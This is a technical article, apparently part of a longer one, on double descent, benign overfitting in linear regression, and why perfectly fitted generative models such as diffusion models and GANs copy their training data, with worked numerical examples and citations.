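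There is no first descent here either, as Li and Goldenfeld (2026) point out in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*. The model always has every relevant feature, so it has no bias to remove. In effect, each row of the table is a different problem, with the same amount of signal spread over more features.

To get the full double descent curve, we have to let the small models omit useful features. Suppose the omitted features hold a share $(1+\gamma)^{-1.5}$ of the signal, so that the most useful features come first. The omitted part acts as extra noise, and the same formula gives the risk a first minimum of about 4.93 near $\gamma=0.1$ and a second of about 4.33 near $\gamma=3.5$. The overparameterised model has the lower minimum, though neither is much better than predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues also describe a more favourable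 case, in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. Each new feature then adds information about those variables, and for natural settings the risk keeps falling as $\gamma$ grows.

More data can increase the excess risk by moving $\gamma$, the ratio of features to examples, closer to 1, just as more parameters can reduce it by moving $\gamma$ further above 1. With 400 features, going from 100 examples to 364 lowers $\gamma$ from 4 to about 1.1 and raises the excess risk from about 4 to more than 10. With 800 examples, the excess risk falls to about 1.

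The ridge column has no peak. The peak comes from fitting noisy data without regularisation, so an experiment that uses regularisation, even unintentionally, may show no peak at any model size.

### Many perfect fits, and the one that training finds

Above the threshold, the training data leave $p-n$ directions undetermined. If one set of coefficients fits perfectly, adding any vector orthogonal to all the training inputs gives another perfect fit, however extreme its predictions on other inputs. These fits all have the same training loss, so the training procedure determines which one is selected.

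Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting coefficients in small steps, finds the minimum-norm perfect fit if it starts from zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the coefficients never gain a component at right angles to all of them, and the minimum-norm fit is the only perfect fit without such a component. A random starting point gives a worse result because, as Li and Goldenfeld show, part of it survives training indefinitely. If the starting coefficients have squared length 5, the excess risk at $\gamma=4$ rises from 4.08 to 7.83, with training error still zero. The second descent thus depends both on having many perfect fits and on a procedure that selects a well-behaved one.

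Benign overfitting requires more than a second descent. A model that fits noisy training data perfectly must also predict nearly as well as the best possible model. This never happens in the isotropic example, because the noise term vanishes only when $p$ is far larger than $n$, and at that point the fit misses nearly all the signal.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, show that the features need very unequal variances. A few directions with high variance should carry the signal, while a very large number with low variance absorb the noise. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the principal directions of the data. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions after the first $k$:

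$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. Up to constants, the noise adds $\sigma^2(k^*/n+n/R_{k^*})$ to the error. Overfitting is benign when this term is small and $r_0$ is small compared with $n$, which keeps the signal from being distorted. Isotropic features can't meet both conditions, because $r_0$ and $R_0$ both equal $p$, and $p$ would have to be both much smaller and much larger than $n$.

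A case that does work has 100 examples, one feature with variance 1 that carries all the signal, and 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.001. Then $r_0$ is 11 and the later directions have rank 10,000. As before, $\sigma^2=1$ and the squared coefficient is 5. Together, the weak features act almost like a ridge penalty, shrinking the useful coefficient by about 9%, which adds 0.04 to the excess risk. Noise adds roughly 0.02. The model therefore has an excess risk of about 0.06, despite having 10,001 coefficients and no training error. The weak features contribute whatever is needed to match the noisy answer at each training input, but at a fresh input they point in almost unrelated directions and contribute very little. Curth borrows the term "spiked-smooth" for such functions.

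The rule for choosing among perfect fits also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies rules that minimise other measures of length. For some of these, such as the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian.

### What double descent refutes

The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so double descent can't refute it. The dispute is over whether variance rises with capacity and whether the classical guarantees explain anything about large models.

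Neal argues that textbooks and introductory courses should stop presenting the trade-off as universal. The formula supports this, because the noise term falls from 10 to 0.33 as $\gamma$ goes from 1.1 to 4. It gives less support to Neal's experimental finding that bias and total variance both fall as networks widen. In the isotropic example, extra parameters past the threshold reduce variance but increase bias, so there is still a trade-off, in the opposite direction. Both can fall together when the smaller models omit relevant features, which is probably closer to what happens in real networks.

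Curth argues that much of the conflict comes from the move from testing models on their training inputs, with freshly drawn answers, to testing them on fresh inputs. Every perfect fit makes the same predictions at the training inputs, so under the older test they all have error $2\sigma^2$ and a second descent is impossible. In the linear example, the excess risk under that test is $\sigma^2\gamma$ up to the threshold and $\sigma^2$ beyond it. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is 0.9 instead of 9, so the peak disappears too. This explains well why classically trained statisticians were surprised, but not why error on fresh inputs falls again. The textbook warning Curth quotes, that a model with zero training error will "typically generalize poorly", is presumably about fresh inputs.

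Curth also cites earlier work with two co-authors that counts the parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs. When plotted against that count, double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression become U-shaped. For the linear example, a natural count of this kind is $n$ times the absorbed noise divided by $\sigma^2$. The fits at $\gamma=4$, 1.8 and 1.1 use $n/3$, $1.25n$ and $10n$ effective parameters, and their excess risks of 4.08, 3.47 and 10.45 form a U. However, the fits at $\gamma=0.5$ and $\gamma=2$ both use $n$ effective parameters but have different excess risks, 1 and 3.5. Also, because this count is proportional to variance, variance rises with complexity by definition.

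Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that decades-old theory already covers these results, though not the theory based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. The simplest version gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before anyone looks at the data. For errors between zero and one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

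If functions that compress to short files get more weight, this becomes a compression bound like the one Lotfi and colleagues use for language models. The bound depends on the particular trained model, so it can differ between Zhang and colleagues' two experiments. Storing random labels from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits per label, which pushes the second term above one and makes the bound uninformative. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the test error of a network with millions of parameters trained on real CIFAR-10 labels. Wilson also reports that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, and that bounds of this type can fall along with the test error.

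The bound is less useful when the labels are noisy. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, observe that a perfect fit has zero training error, so the gap between its training and test error can never be smaller than the noise level. This bound is looser still. Suppose there are two classes and a tenth of the labels are flipped at random. A perfect fit has to store the flips, which takes at least 0.47 bits per label on average, so the bound typically can't go below about 40%, while a benign fit would be wrong about 10% of the time. Wilson's argument is therefore convincing for large networks on fairly clean data, but this bound can't establish benign overfitting on noisy data.

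Sterkenburg and colleagues agree with Wilson that these results don't contradict classical theory, since a complex class of functions can generalise well without a guarantee. But they object to explaining the success of perfect fits by saying that training favours simple functions, because they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. The linear example supports this objection when simplicity is measured by length. Between $\gamma=1.8$ and $\gamma=4$, the squared length of the fit falls from 4.03 to 1.58 while its excess risk rises. The same minimum-norm rule achieves an excess risk of 0.06 with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, but at best 3.47 above the threshold with isotropic features. Wilson's bound is a theorem about individual functions, but it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated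 functions. A preference for short or compressible functions helps only to the extent that it suits the data.

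## Why a perfect fit makes a generative model copy its data

A preference for well-behaved fits can only help if there are several perfect fits to choose from. A regressor with enough parameters has many, but a model that learns a distribution by maximum likelihood has exactly one, however large the model is, and sampling from that fit returns training examples.

### The likelihood has a single maximiser

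Take discrete data such as strings, and let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution. In nats, the training loss of any model $q$ is

$$L_{\text{train}}(q) = -\sum_x \hat P(x)\log q(x) = H(\hat P) + D_{\text{KL}}(\hat P\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(\hat P)$ doesn't depend on $q$, so the training loss is lowest where the divergence is lowest. For any positive $u$, $\log u\le u-1$, with equality only at $u=1$. Applying this to $u=q(x)/\hat P(x)$ for each training string gives

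$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\hat P\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{training set}}\hat P(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{\hat P(x)}\;\le\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{training set}}\big(q(x)-\hat P(x)\big)\;\le\;0.$$

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $q(x)=\hat P(x)$ for every training string. The probabilities of the training strings then sum to one, so $q$ assigns zero probability to every other string.

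The proof works because probabilities sum to one. A regressor's training loss depends only on its predictions at the $n$ training inputs, so it can predict anything elsewhere without changing that loss. Any probability that a generative model gives to an unseen string has to come from the training strings, which raises the training loss. Extra parameters may give the model more ways to represent the empirical distribution, but that distribution is still the only perfect fit.

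As in the four-string example, the test loss is infinite if even one possible string is missing from the training set, and some usually are. In that example, a newly drawn string has on average a 26% chance of being absent from a training set of four. With about a million equally likely strings and 1,000 training examples, the chance is 99.9%.

A model that fits the training data almost perfectly can have a finite test loss, but it still mostly copies. Let $u$ be the total probability that a model gives to strings outside the training set. The training strings share the remaining $1-u$, so the training loss is at least $-\log(1-u)$ above its minimum. A model within 0.01 nats of the minimum therefore produces a new string at most 1% of the time. Its test loss can still be respectable, like that of the earlier model that copied half the time. If a model copies 99% of the time and otherwise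 follows the true distribution $P$, its test loss is at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, above that of $P$ itself.

The argument applies only partly to language models, because people usually give them a prompt. A perfect fit gives zero probability to the first token at which a new text departs from every training example, so without a prompt, all perfect fits produce the same copies. But the training loss does not depend on the model's predictions after that token. If a user supplies a prompt that appears in no training text, the continuation is as unconstrained as a regressor's prediction at a new input, and perfect fits can differ in how well they continue it.

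For continuous data, one can raise the likelihood without limit by placing a bell curve on each training example and making the curves narrower. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the limit, a sufficiently rich model puts all its probability on the data points. Kernel density estimation, an older method that also places a bell curve on each example, avoids this by choosing the width carefully. The best fit for a diffusion model is the same collection of bell curves, with their width set by the added noise.

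### The denoising loss and its minimiser

Consider one noise level. Take a training example $x_i$ made of $d$ numbers and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number. (From here on, $\sigma$ refers to this added noise, not to noise in the answers of a regression problem.) A denoiser $D$ receives the noisy version and has to recover $x_i$. Its training loss is

$$L(D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|D(x_i+\sigma z)-x_i\|^2\big],$$

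where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives the minimiser in a few lines. Let $\varphi_\sigma(y-x_i)$ be the probability density with which $x_i$ turns into the noisy point $y$. The loss is then an integral over all noisy points:

$$L(D)=\int\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\sigma(y-x_i)\,\|D(y)-x_i\|^2\,dy.$$

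For an unrestricted denoiser, the output at one point doesn't affect the loss at any other, so we can minimise separately at each $y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of the training examples:

$$D^*(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The weight $w_i(y)$ is the probability that $y$ came from $x_i$, given that it came from some training example.

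The noised training set has density $\hat p_\sigma(y)=\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\sigma(y-x_i)$, a mixture of $n$ Gaussians centred on the training examples. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log\hat p_\sigma(y)=\frac{D^*(y)-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best denoiser is therefore equivalent to the exact score of this mixture, usually called the empirical score.

The loss looks like an ordinary regression loss, but its minimiser is unique because Gaussian noise can move a training example to any point in space, so the value of $D$ at every point affects the loss. The minimum is also above zero, as Marion and Wu note. A noisy point could have come from more than one example, and its position doesn't determine which one.

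Suppose the true distribution is a standard Gaussian in one dimension and the training set consists of just −1 and 1. The best denoiser for the true distribution is $y/(1+\sigma^2)$, and the best for the training set is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. At the noisy point $y=0.5$ they give:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Best output, true distribution | Best output, training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
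| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

When there is a lot of noise, the ideal denoiser for the true data distribution nearly agrees with the denoiser that fits the training set perfectly. As the noise falls, the ideal denoiser returns something close to its input, while the perfectly fitted one returns the nearest training example.

In practice, training uses a finite number of noise draws. With $m$ noisy versions of each of $n$ images, the loss depends on the network's output at only $nm$ points, so a large enough network can bring it to zero and many perfect fits exist again. Urfin and colleagues find that the model still copies its training data. The noisy versions form a cluster around each training image, and among the many perfect fits, training selects ones close to the empirical score. The same kind of selection can make overfitting benign in regression.

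A linear model shows how the noise removes the choice between fits. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear score with a linear regressor that maps $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers. With $n<d$ examples and noiseless answers, the perfect regression fits form a family with $d(d-n)$ dimensions, which is 6.4 million for $d=3{,}072$ and 1,000 examples. Score matching allows only one linear score, $-(\hat\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the mean-zero training data. This formula ignores a rescaling of the data that is negligible at low noise.

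In a direction where the training examples do not vary but the true variance is 1, a minimum-norm regressor has zero slope and misses any signal there. The fitted score has a slope of $-1/\sigma^2$, while the correct slope is $-1/(1+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=0.1$, these are −100 and −0.99. The training set contains no information about this direction, but the added noise varies along it, so the loss still determines a slope, which is about 100 times too steep.

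### Why sampling returns training examples

Sampling starts from a point of pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ gradually to zero. In the deterministic version of the sampler, the point moves according to

$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma}=\frac{y-D(y)}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the denoiser is $D^*$ and one training example $x_i$ has almost all the weight. Then $D^*(y)$ is nearly $x_i$, and the equation has the solution $y-x_i=c\,\sigma$ for some constant vector $c$. The difference between the sample and the training example shrinks in proportion to the noise level and reaches zero at $\sigma=0$.

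One example does end up with almost all the weight, because the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{w_j(y)}{w_i(y)}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-x_j\|^2-\|y-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and for any $y$ closer to $x_i$ than to $x_j$, this tends to zero with $\sigma$. Baptista and colleagues turn the idea into a proof that the deterministic sampler memorises, by dividing space into the regions closest to each training example. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the random version of the sampler as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024), sampling with the empirical score always reproduces training examples, apart from numerical error. If the sampler stops slightly before $\sigma=0$, the output is a training example with faint noise on it.

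*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) notes that with high-dimensional data, a single example has almost all the weight from very early in sampling. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, have 3,072 numbers each, scaled here to lie between −1 and 1. If two of them differ by 0.5 per number (as a root mean square), their squared distance is 768. If we add noise with $\sigma=2$ to one of them, the noise is four times as large as the difference between the images, and a person would see only static. Yet the weight of the other image is typically smaller by a factor of about $e^{96}$. Even 50,000 other images at that distance would have a negligible combined weight.

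*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* also stresses that the empirical score does not represent real diffusion models. Limited training time, capacity and architecture tend to prevent trained networks from reaching it. Dar and colleagues point out that when real models do copy, they may reproduce only some of the training data, while the exact minimiser copies all of it.

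### An impossibility theorem

Real models do not reach the minimiser. Farghly and colleagues prove a limit on how closely a model can fit the empirical score and still do well on new data, and the limit applies to any network and any training procedure.

The theorem concerns two errors, both measured in nats. Let $t$ measure how far the noising has gone, with $\sigma\approx\sqrt{2t}$ when $t$ is small, and let $p_t$ and $\hat p_t$ be the noised versions of the true distribution and the training set. The test score error of a learned score $s$ is the expected squared distance between $s$ and $\nabla\log p_t$ at noised fresh examples, summed over all $t$ from the sampler's stopping point upwards. The training score error is the same quantity with $\nabla\log\hat p_t$ and noised training examples, so it is zero at the minimiser. The upper bound on the KL divergence mentioned earlier is the test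 score error plus a small contribution from the sampler's starting point.

The bound also depends on the data's intrinsic dimension $d'$, technically called the lower Rényi dimension. The probability that two independent examples lie within a small distance $r$ of each other shrinks roughly like $r^{d'}$, so close pairs are rarer when $d'$ is larger. Data spread over a smooth 30-dimensional surface has $d'=30$, even if each example consists of thousands of numbers.

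Suppose sampling stops at noise level $\sigma$, and both errors, averaged over training sets, are at most 1/32. Then, if $\sigma$ is small enough,

$$n\ge\big(8\sigma\sqrt d\big)^{-d'/2}.$$

The required number of examples grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. If the sampler runs to zero noise, no number of examples is enough.

A simpler lemma conveys the idea at a single noise level. The relative Fisher information measures how far apart two scores are:

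$$J(\hat p_t\,\|\,p_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat p_t}\big[\|\nabla\log\hat p_t(y)-\nabla\log p_t(y)\|^2\big].$$

For any vectors $a$, $b$ and $s$, we have $\|a-b\|^2\le2\|a-s\|^2+2\|s-b\|^2$, so $s$ can't be close to both $a$ and $b$ if they are far apart. Let $a$ be the empirical score and $b$ the true score, and average over noised training examples and over training sets. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{training score error}+\text{test score error}\big]\ge\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat p_t\,\|\,p_t)\big].$$

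As the noise vanishes, $\hat p_t$ turns into a set of spikes and the right-hand side goes to infinity, provided the true distribution is reasonably smooth.

One step in this proof limits what it covers. It replaces noised training examples with noised fresh ones in the second term, which is valid only if $s$ does not depend on the training set. A trained score obviously does. The proof of the theorem gets around this by comparing distributions instead of scores. If both errors are small, the distribution of the model's samples is close to $p_t$ and also to $\hat p_t$, so $p_t$ and $\hat p_t$ must be close to each other. In $d$ dimensions the added noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so nearly all of $\hat p_t$ lies within about that distance of a training example. The same can hold for much of $p_t$ only if a fresh example has a fair chance of landing near one of the $n$ training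 examples. With $\rho(r)$ for the probability that two independent examples lie within $r$ of each other, the proof arrives at

$$n\,\rho\big(8\sigma\sqrt d\big)\ge0.195.$$

Replacing $\rho(r)$ with a power of $r$ then gives the exponential formula.

For images with 3,072 numbers, the formula requires the following minimum numbers of examples:

| Final noise $\sigma$ | $8\sigma\sqrt d$ | $d'=20$ | $d'=30$ | $d'=100$ |
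|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.44 | 3,400 | 200,000 | $5\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.002 | 0.89 | 3 | 6 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 2.22 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the formula at $\sigma=0.001$ would rule out both errors being small if the intrinsic dimension were 27 or more. At $\sigma=0.002$ it constrains the errors very little, and it stops constraining them at about $\sigma=0.0023$, where $8\sigma\sqrt d$ reaches 1.

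This weakens the claim by Farghly and colleagues that benign overfitting won't occur in most practical settings. They cite stopping times of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ as typical, which correspond to $\sigma$ of about 0.045 and 0.0045. The formula is vacuous at both values for images of this size. At the smaller value, even 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits narrowly miss the cut-off. Common training schemes also give less weight to low noise levels, so the theorem applies at a higher noise level, which weakens it further.

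The cut-off at 1 is arbitrary, however, because it depends on the units used to measure the pixels. The inequality with $\rho$ has no such cut-off and is more informative for images. At low noise, the argument also works with a distance of about $2.1\sigma\sqrt d$ in place of $8\sigma\sqrt d$, which is a typical difference of $2.1\sigma$ per number. With 256 brightness levels between −1 and 1, this is about one level at the stopping time $10^{-5}$ and 12 levels at $10^{-3}$. Two unrelated photographs will rarely match so closely. If one pair in a million did, making both errors small would require at least 195,000 examples. If one pair in a billion did, it would require at least 195 million. The practical conclusion therefore probably holds for modest datasets, but it depends on how often images nearly coincide and doesn't follow from the exponential formula.

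The thresholds are also strict, because the limit of 1/32 of a nat applies to a whole image, not to each pixel. For the exact score of the half-copying model, both errors are at most $\log 2$ (0.69 nats) at any sample size, or about 0.0002 nats per number in these images. The theorem therefore rules out a near-exact match to both the training set and the truth, but a model can match both fairly well while copying half its output.

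Even with an exponentially large training set, a model with a perfect fit would still generate training examples with a little noise. The noised training set would be close to the noised true distribution, so copying would no longer increase the test error. Baptista and colleagues mention a known example, a score with a small error that only generates blurred versions of the training data.

### Adversarial networks

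A similar argument applies to GANs, which have no explicit likelihood. In *Double Descent and Other Interpolation Phenomena in GANs*, Luzi, Dar and Baraniuk (2021) consider training that minimises a distance between the generated distribution and a fixed target, such as the empirical distribution. The distance can be any metric or any f-divergence, such as the KL divergence. Both are zero only when the two distributions are equal, so every generator with zero training loss produces exactly the target distribution. All perfect fits therefore have the same test error, so there can be no second descent among them.

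They illustrate this with a linear GAN, which multiplies a latent vector $z$ of $k$ random numbers by a matrix $G$. When the target is a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data, principal component analysis gives an optimal generator by keeping the $k$ directions in which the data vary most. As $k$ grew, test error fell until $k$ was near the true number of hidden dimensions, rose until $k$ reached the number of training examples, and then stayed constant. Infinitely many matrices still fit perfectly, because rotating the latent vectors changes $G$ without changing the distribution of the samples.

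The constant test error is separate from copying. A perfect fit to this Gaussian target produces new points, because the target is a smooth distribution over the directions that the training examples span. A perfect generator has to map its random inputs onto the $n$ training examples only when the target is the empirical distribution.

The result also assumes that the discriminator can detect any difference between two distributions. A real discriminator is a finite network and can miss some differences. Luzi and colleagues discuss this case, in which the distance between two different distributions can be zero. A generator could then fit the training data perfectly without copying it, and different perfect fits could produce different distributions. Their test errors would still be equal when measured with the same distance, so a stricter measure would be needed to tell them apart.

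Double descent returned when Luzi and colleagues supplied latent vectors as supervision. They first gave the model the true latent vector behind each training example, which turns the task into a regression from $z$ to $x$. Test error peaked when $k$ equalled the number of examples, but the second descent brought no improvement. They then used random latent vectors instead. This has some basis, because a rotation of the latent space can turn any vector into any other of the same length, and random vectors with many entries all have nearly the same length.

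In the main experiments, the data had 10 hidden dimensions and 64 visible ones, and the training set had 20 examples. With made-up latent vectors, the overparameterised models beat the ordinary linear GAN. Another version of the loss gave a triple descent, with peaks at $k=20$ and $k=64$. A more strongly regularised version gave no double descent.

A short calculation shows where the peak at $k=20$ comes from. Suppose every example has a made-up latent vector and training finds the minimum-norm perfect fit. Let the columns of $X$ be the training examples and those of $Z$ their latent vectors. For $k>n+1$, the generated samples have covariance

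$$X(Z^\top Z)^{-1}X^\top,\qquad\text{which averages}\qquad\frac{XX^\top}{k-n-1}.$$

The sample covariance is $XX^\top/n$. With 20 examples, the generated covariance is on average 20 times too large at $k=22$, correct at $k=41$ and too small beyond that. As in linear regression, the cause is that the fit has to invert a nearly singular matrix. Dar and colleagues attribute the lack of a peak in principal component analysis to the absence of any such inversion.

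This model fits all its training pairs exactly and still generates new points, because the pairs fix its output at only 20 latent vectors and a newly sampled $z$ almost never equals one of them. Whether a perfect fit has to copy therefore depends on whether the loss determines the model's output for every random input, as a loss on the whole distribution does, or only for the inputs in the training pairs.

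The evidence from nonlinear GANs is thinner. Luzi and colleagues trained 430 GANs on 4,096 handwritten digits, varying only the latent dimension. When they supplied latent vectors, they saw double descent after 3,000 passes through the data. Without those vectors, test error dipped and then rose to high levels as the latent dimension grew. Longer training reduced this rise, and late in training the GANs without supplied vectors sometimes did better than those with them. They say a suitable setting was hard to find, partly because latent dimension is a poor measure of a deep network's capacity.

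Other work on GANs has looked at training time instead of size. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analyse a simplified model that generalises well if training stops early but converges to the empirical distribution if training continues. They also prove that the same model can converge to any distribution, so limited capacity can't explain why it generalises when stopped early. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports a matching trend in practice, with generated images moving closer to the training data as training continues. It adds that there may be no single stopping time that suits the whole distribution, because a GAN can memorise one part of the data while it still underfits another.

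## Bias and variance in diffusion models as they grow

A diffusion model that fully minimised its denoising loss would copy its training set. Finite networks only approach this, and how close they come depends partly on their size. Urfin and colleagues study this dependence by solving a simplified diffusion model mathematically and training image networks of many sizes. Both show double descent in the test loss, but the second descent ends above the first minimum. The researchers explain this gap by splitting the loss into bias and variance.

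### The error of a learned score

Noise enters here in a slightly different form. At diffusion time $t$, an example $x$ becomes

$$y=e^{-t}x+\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,z,\qquad \Delta_t=1-e^{-2t},$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The example shrinks as the noise grows, so data with unit variance keep unit variance. At $t=0.1$ the noise makes up 18% of that variance, and at $t=0.01$ about 2%.

Training adjusts the score $s$ so that $\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,s(y)$ is close to $-z$. Among all the ways of arriving at the same $y$, the average of $-z$ is $\sqrt{\Delta_t}$ times the true score $\nabla\log P_t(y)$. The error therefore has two parts: $\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,(s-\nabla\log P_t)$, and a remainder that averages to zero at every $y$. Squaring removes the cross term, as it did for squared error in regression. Splitting $s$ around its average $\bar s$ over many training runs removes another, which leaves,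 per coordinate,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{test}}]=C_t+\Delta_t\Big(\underbrace{\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}_y\|\nabla\log P_t-\bar s\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}_y\mathbb{E}\|s-\bar s\|^2}_{\text{variance}}\Big).$$

$C_t$ is the loss of the true score. The runs differ in their training sets, noise draws and random starting weights, so this variance covers more than sensitivity to the training set.

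If each learned score is the gradient of a log-density, then their average $\bar s$ is the score of the normalised geometric mean of those densities, which is the average model Heskes chose for log-likelihood. This follows because the gradient of an average logarithm is the average of the gradients. The geometric mean was undefined for models that copy their data, but it is defined here because the added noise makes every density positive.

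### The curve in a solvable model

The simplified model is a network with one hidden layer,

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\,A\tanh\!\Big(\frac{Wy}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the fixed random weights of the $p$ features, and training adjusts only $A$. The data are standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, so the true score is $-y$. Each of the $n$ examples has $m$ noise draws, which stay fixed throughout training, and a small ridge penalty limits the size of $A$.

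George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, had already solved this model for one noise draw per example and for infinitely many. They found that extra noise draws improve the learned score when $p<n$, but push the model towards the score of the training set when $p>n$, which George and colleagues define as memorisation.

Urfin and colleagues extend the solution to any number of draws. Their equations apply when $d$, $n$ and $p$ are all large and in fixed proportion. They derive the equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general but has given the same results as rigorous methods on this type of problem. Their simulations agree with the equations.

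Solving the equations for $n=8d$ and $t=0.1$, with no ridge penalty, gives the errors below. Each total is bias plus variance. The true score has a total of 0, and a model that always outputs zero has a total of 1.

| $p/n$ | One copy: total | Four copies: bias | Four copies: variance | Four copies: total | Unlimited copies: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
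| 1/8 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1/4 | 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.17 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.78 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | infinite | infinite | 5.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 0.87 | 3.7 | 16.7 |
| no limit | 0.63 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 3.1 | 20.4 |

With one copy, the task is ordinary regression with noisy answers. Error peaks at $p=n$, and the largest models have the lowest error. With four copies, the peak moves to $p=4n$, consistent with the rule $p=nm$. Error falls again after the peak but levels off at 3.1, about seven times the minimum before the peak and three times the error of a model that outputs zero. With unlimited copies, the peak moves to infinite $p$, so error never falls a second time and the curve is U-shaped.

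Urfin and colleagues place the start of the rise at $p$ near $n$, regardless of the number of copies, and find that between $n$ and $nm$ the test loss depends only on the ratio $p/n$. "Near $n$" is best read as describing how the start of the rise scales with the amount of data. In this example the minimum comes earlier, at a quarter of $n$ or less.

Variance rises sharply around the peak and then decays, as in regression. Bias almost vanishes at a quarter of $n$, then climbs to 2.8 by the threshold and does not fall afterwards. In the curves that Urfin and colleagues plot, bias keeps rising for a while after the peak because they include a small ridge penalty. Without the penalty, the equations give a constant bias from the threshold onwards.

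### Why more capacity increases the bias

The $m$ noisy copies of one training example form a cluster around $e^{-t}x_i$. Within that cluster, the best prediction of the score is

$$-\frac{y-e^{-t}x_i}{\Delta_t},$$

which has slope $-1/\Delta_t$, or about −5.5 at $t=0.1$. Over the whole population the correct slope is −1. The two differ because a point inside a known cluster can have strayed from the centre only through noise, whereas a fresh point is far from the origin mostly because its clean example was.

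A small model can't treat the clusters separately, so its slope stays near −1. A large one can use its nonlinear features to store a separate offset, $e^{-t}x_i/\Delta_t$, for each cluster, so that the steep slope fits the whole training set. At a fresh point none of the stored offsets applies, but the slope is still steep. Every training set produces the same steep slope, so averaging over training sets doesn't remove the resulting error, and it counts as bias. With unlimited copies, the slope of the largest models reaches −5.5 and the bias is $(5.5-1)^2$, or 20.4 using the unrounded slope. With four copies, the slope reaches only about −2.7. With one copy, there is no spread within a cluster to fit, and the slope stays close to −1.

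Urfin and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of bias. In small models, bias is the usual error from limited capacity, and it shrinks as the models grow. In large models, bias comes from the training objective. Training moves the model towards the score of the noised training set, which differs from the true score, and extra capacity only brings the model closer to that wrong target.

A third loss, computed on the training examples with fresh noise, supports this account. Up to a constant, it measures the model's distance from the training set's own score. In both the theory and the image networks, this loss becomes very small past the threshold. The models fit their fixed noise draws almost perfectly and still predict new noise on the same examples well. This is a kind of benign overfitting, but with respect to the training set rather than the population, and Urfin and colleagues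 call the result "malign overfitting".

More data doesn't remove this bias unless the amount is exponential in the dimension. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, analyses infinitely wide networks whose weights barely move during training. With more than one noise copy, the bias at the end of training stays at the same order of magnitude however large $n/d$ becomes, and it grows like $1/t^2$ as the noise vanishes. The variance, however, shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$.

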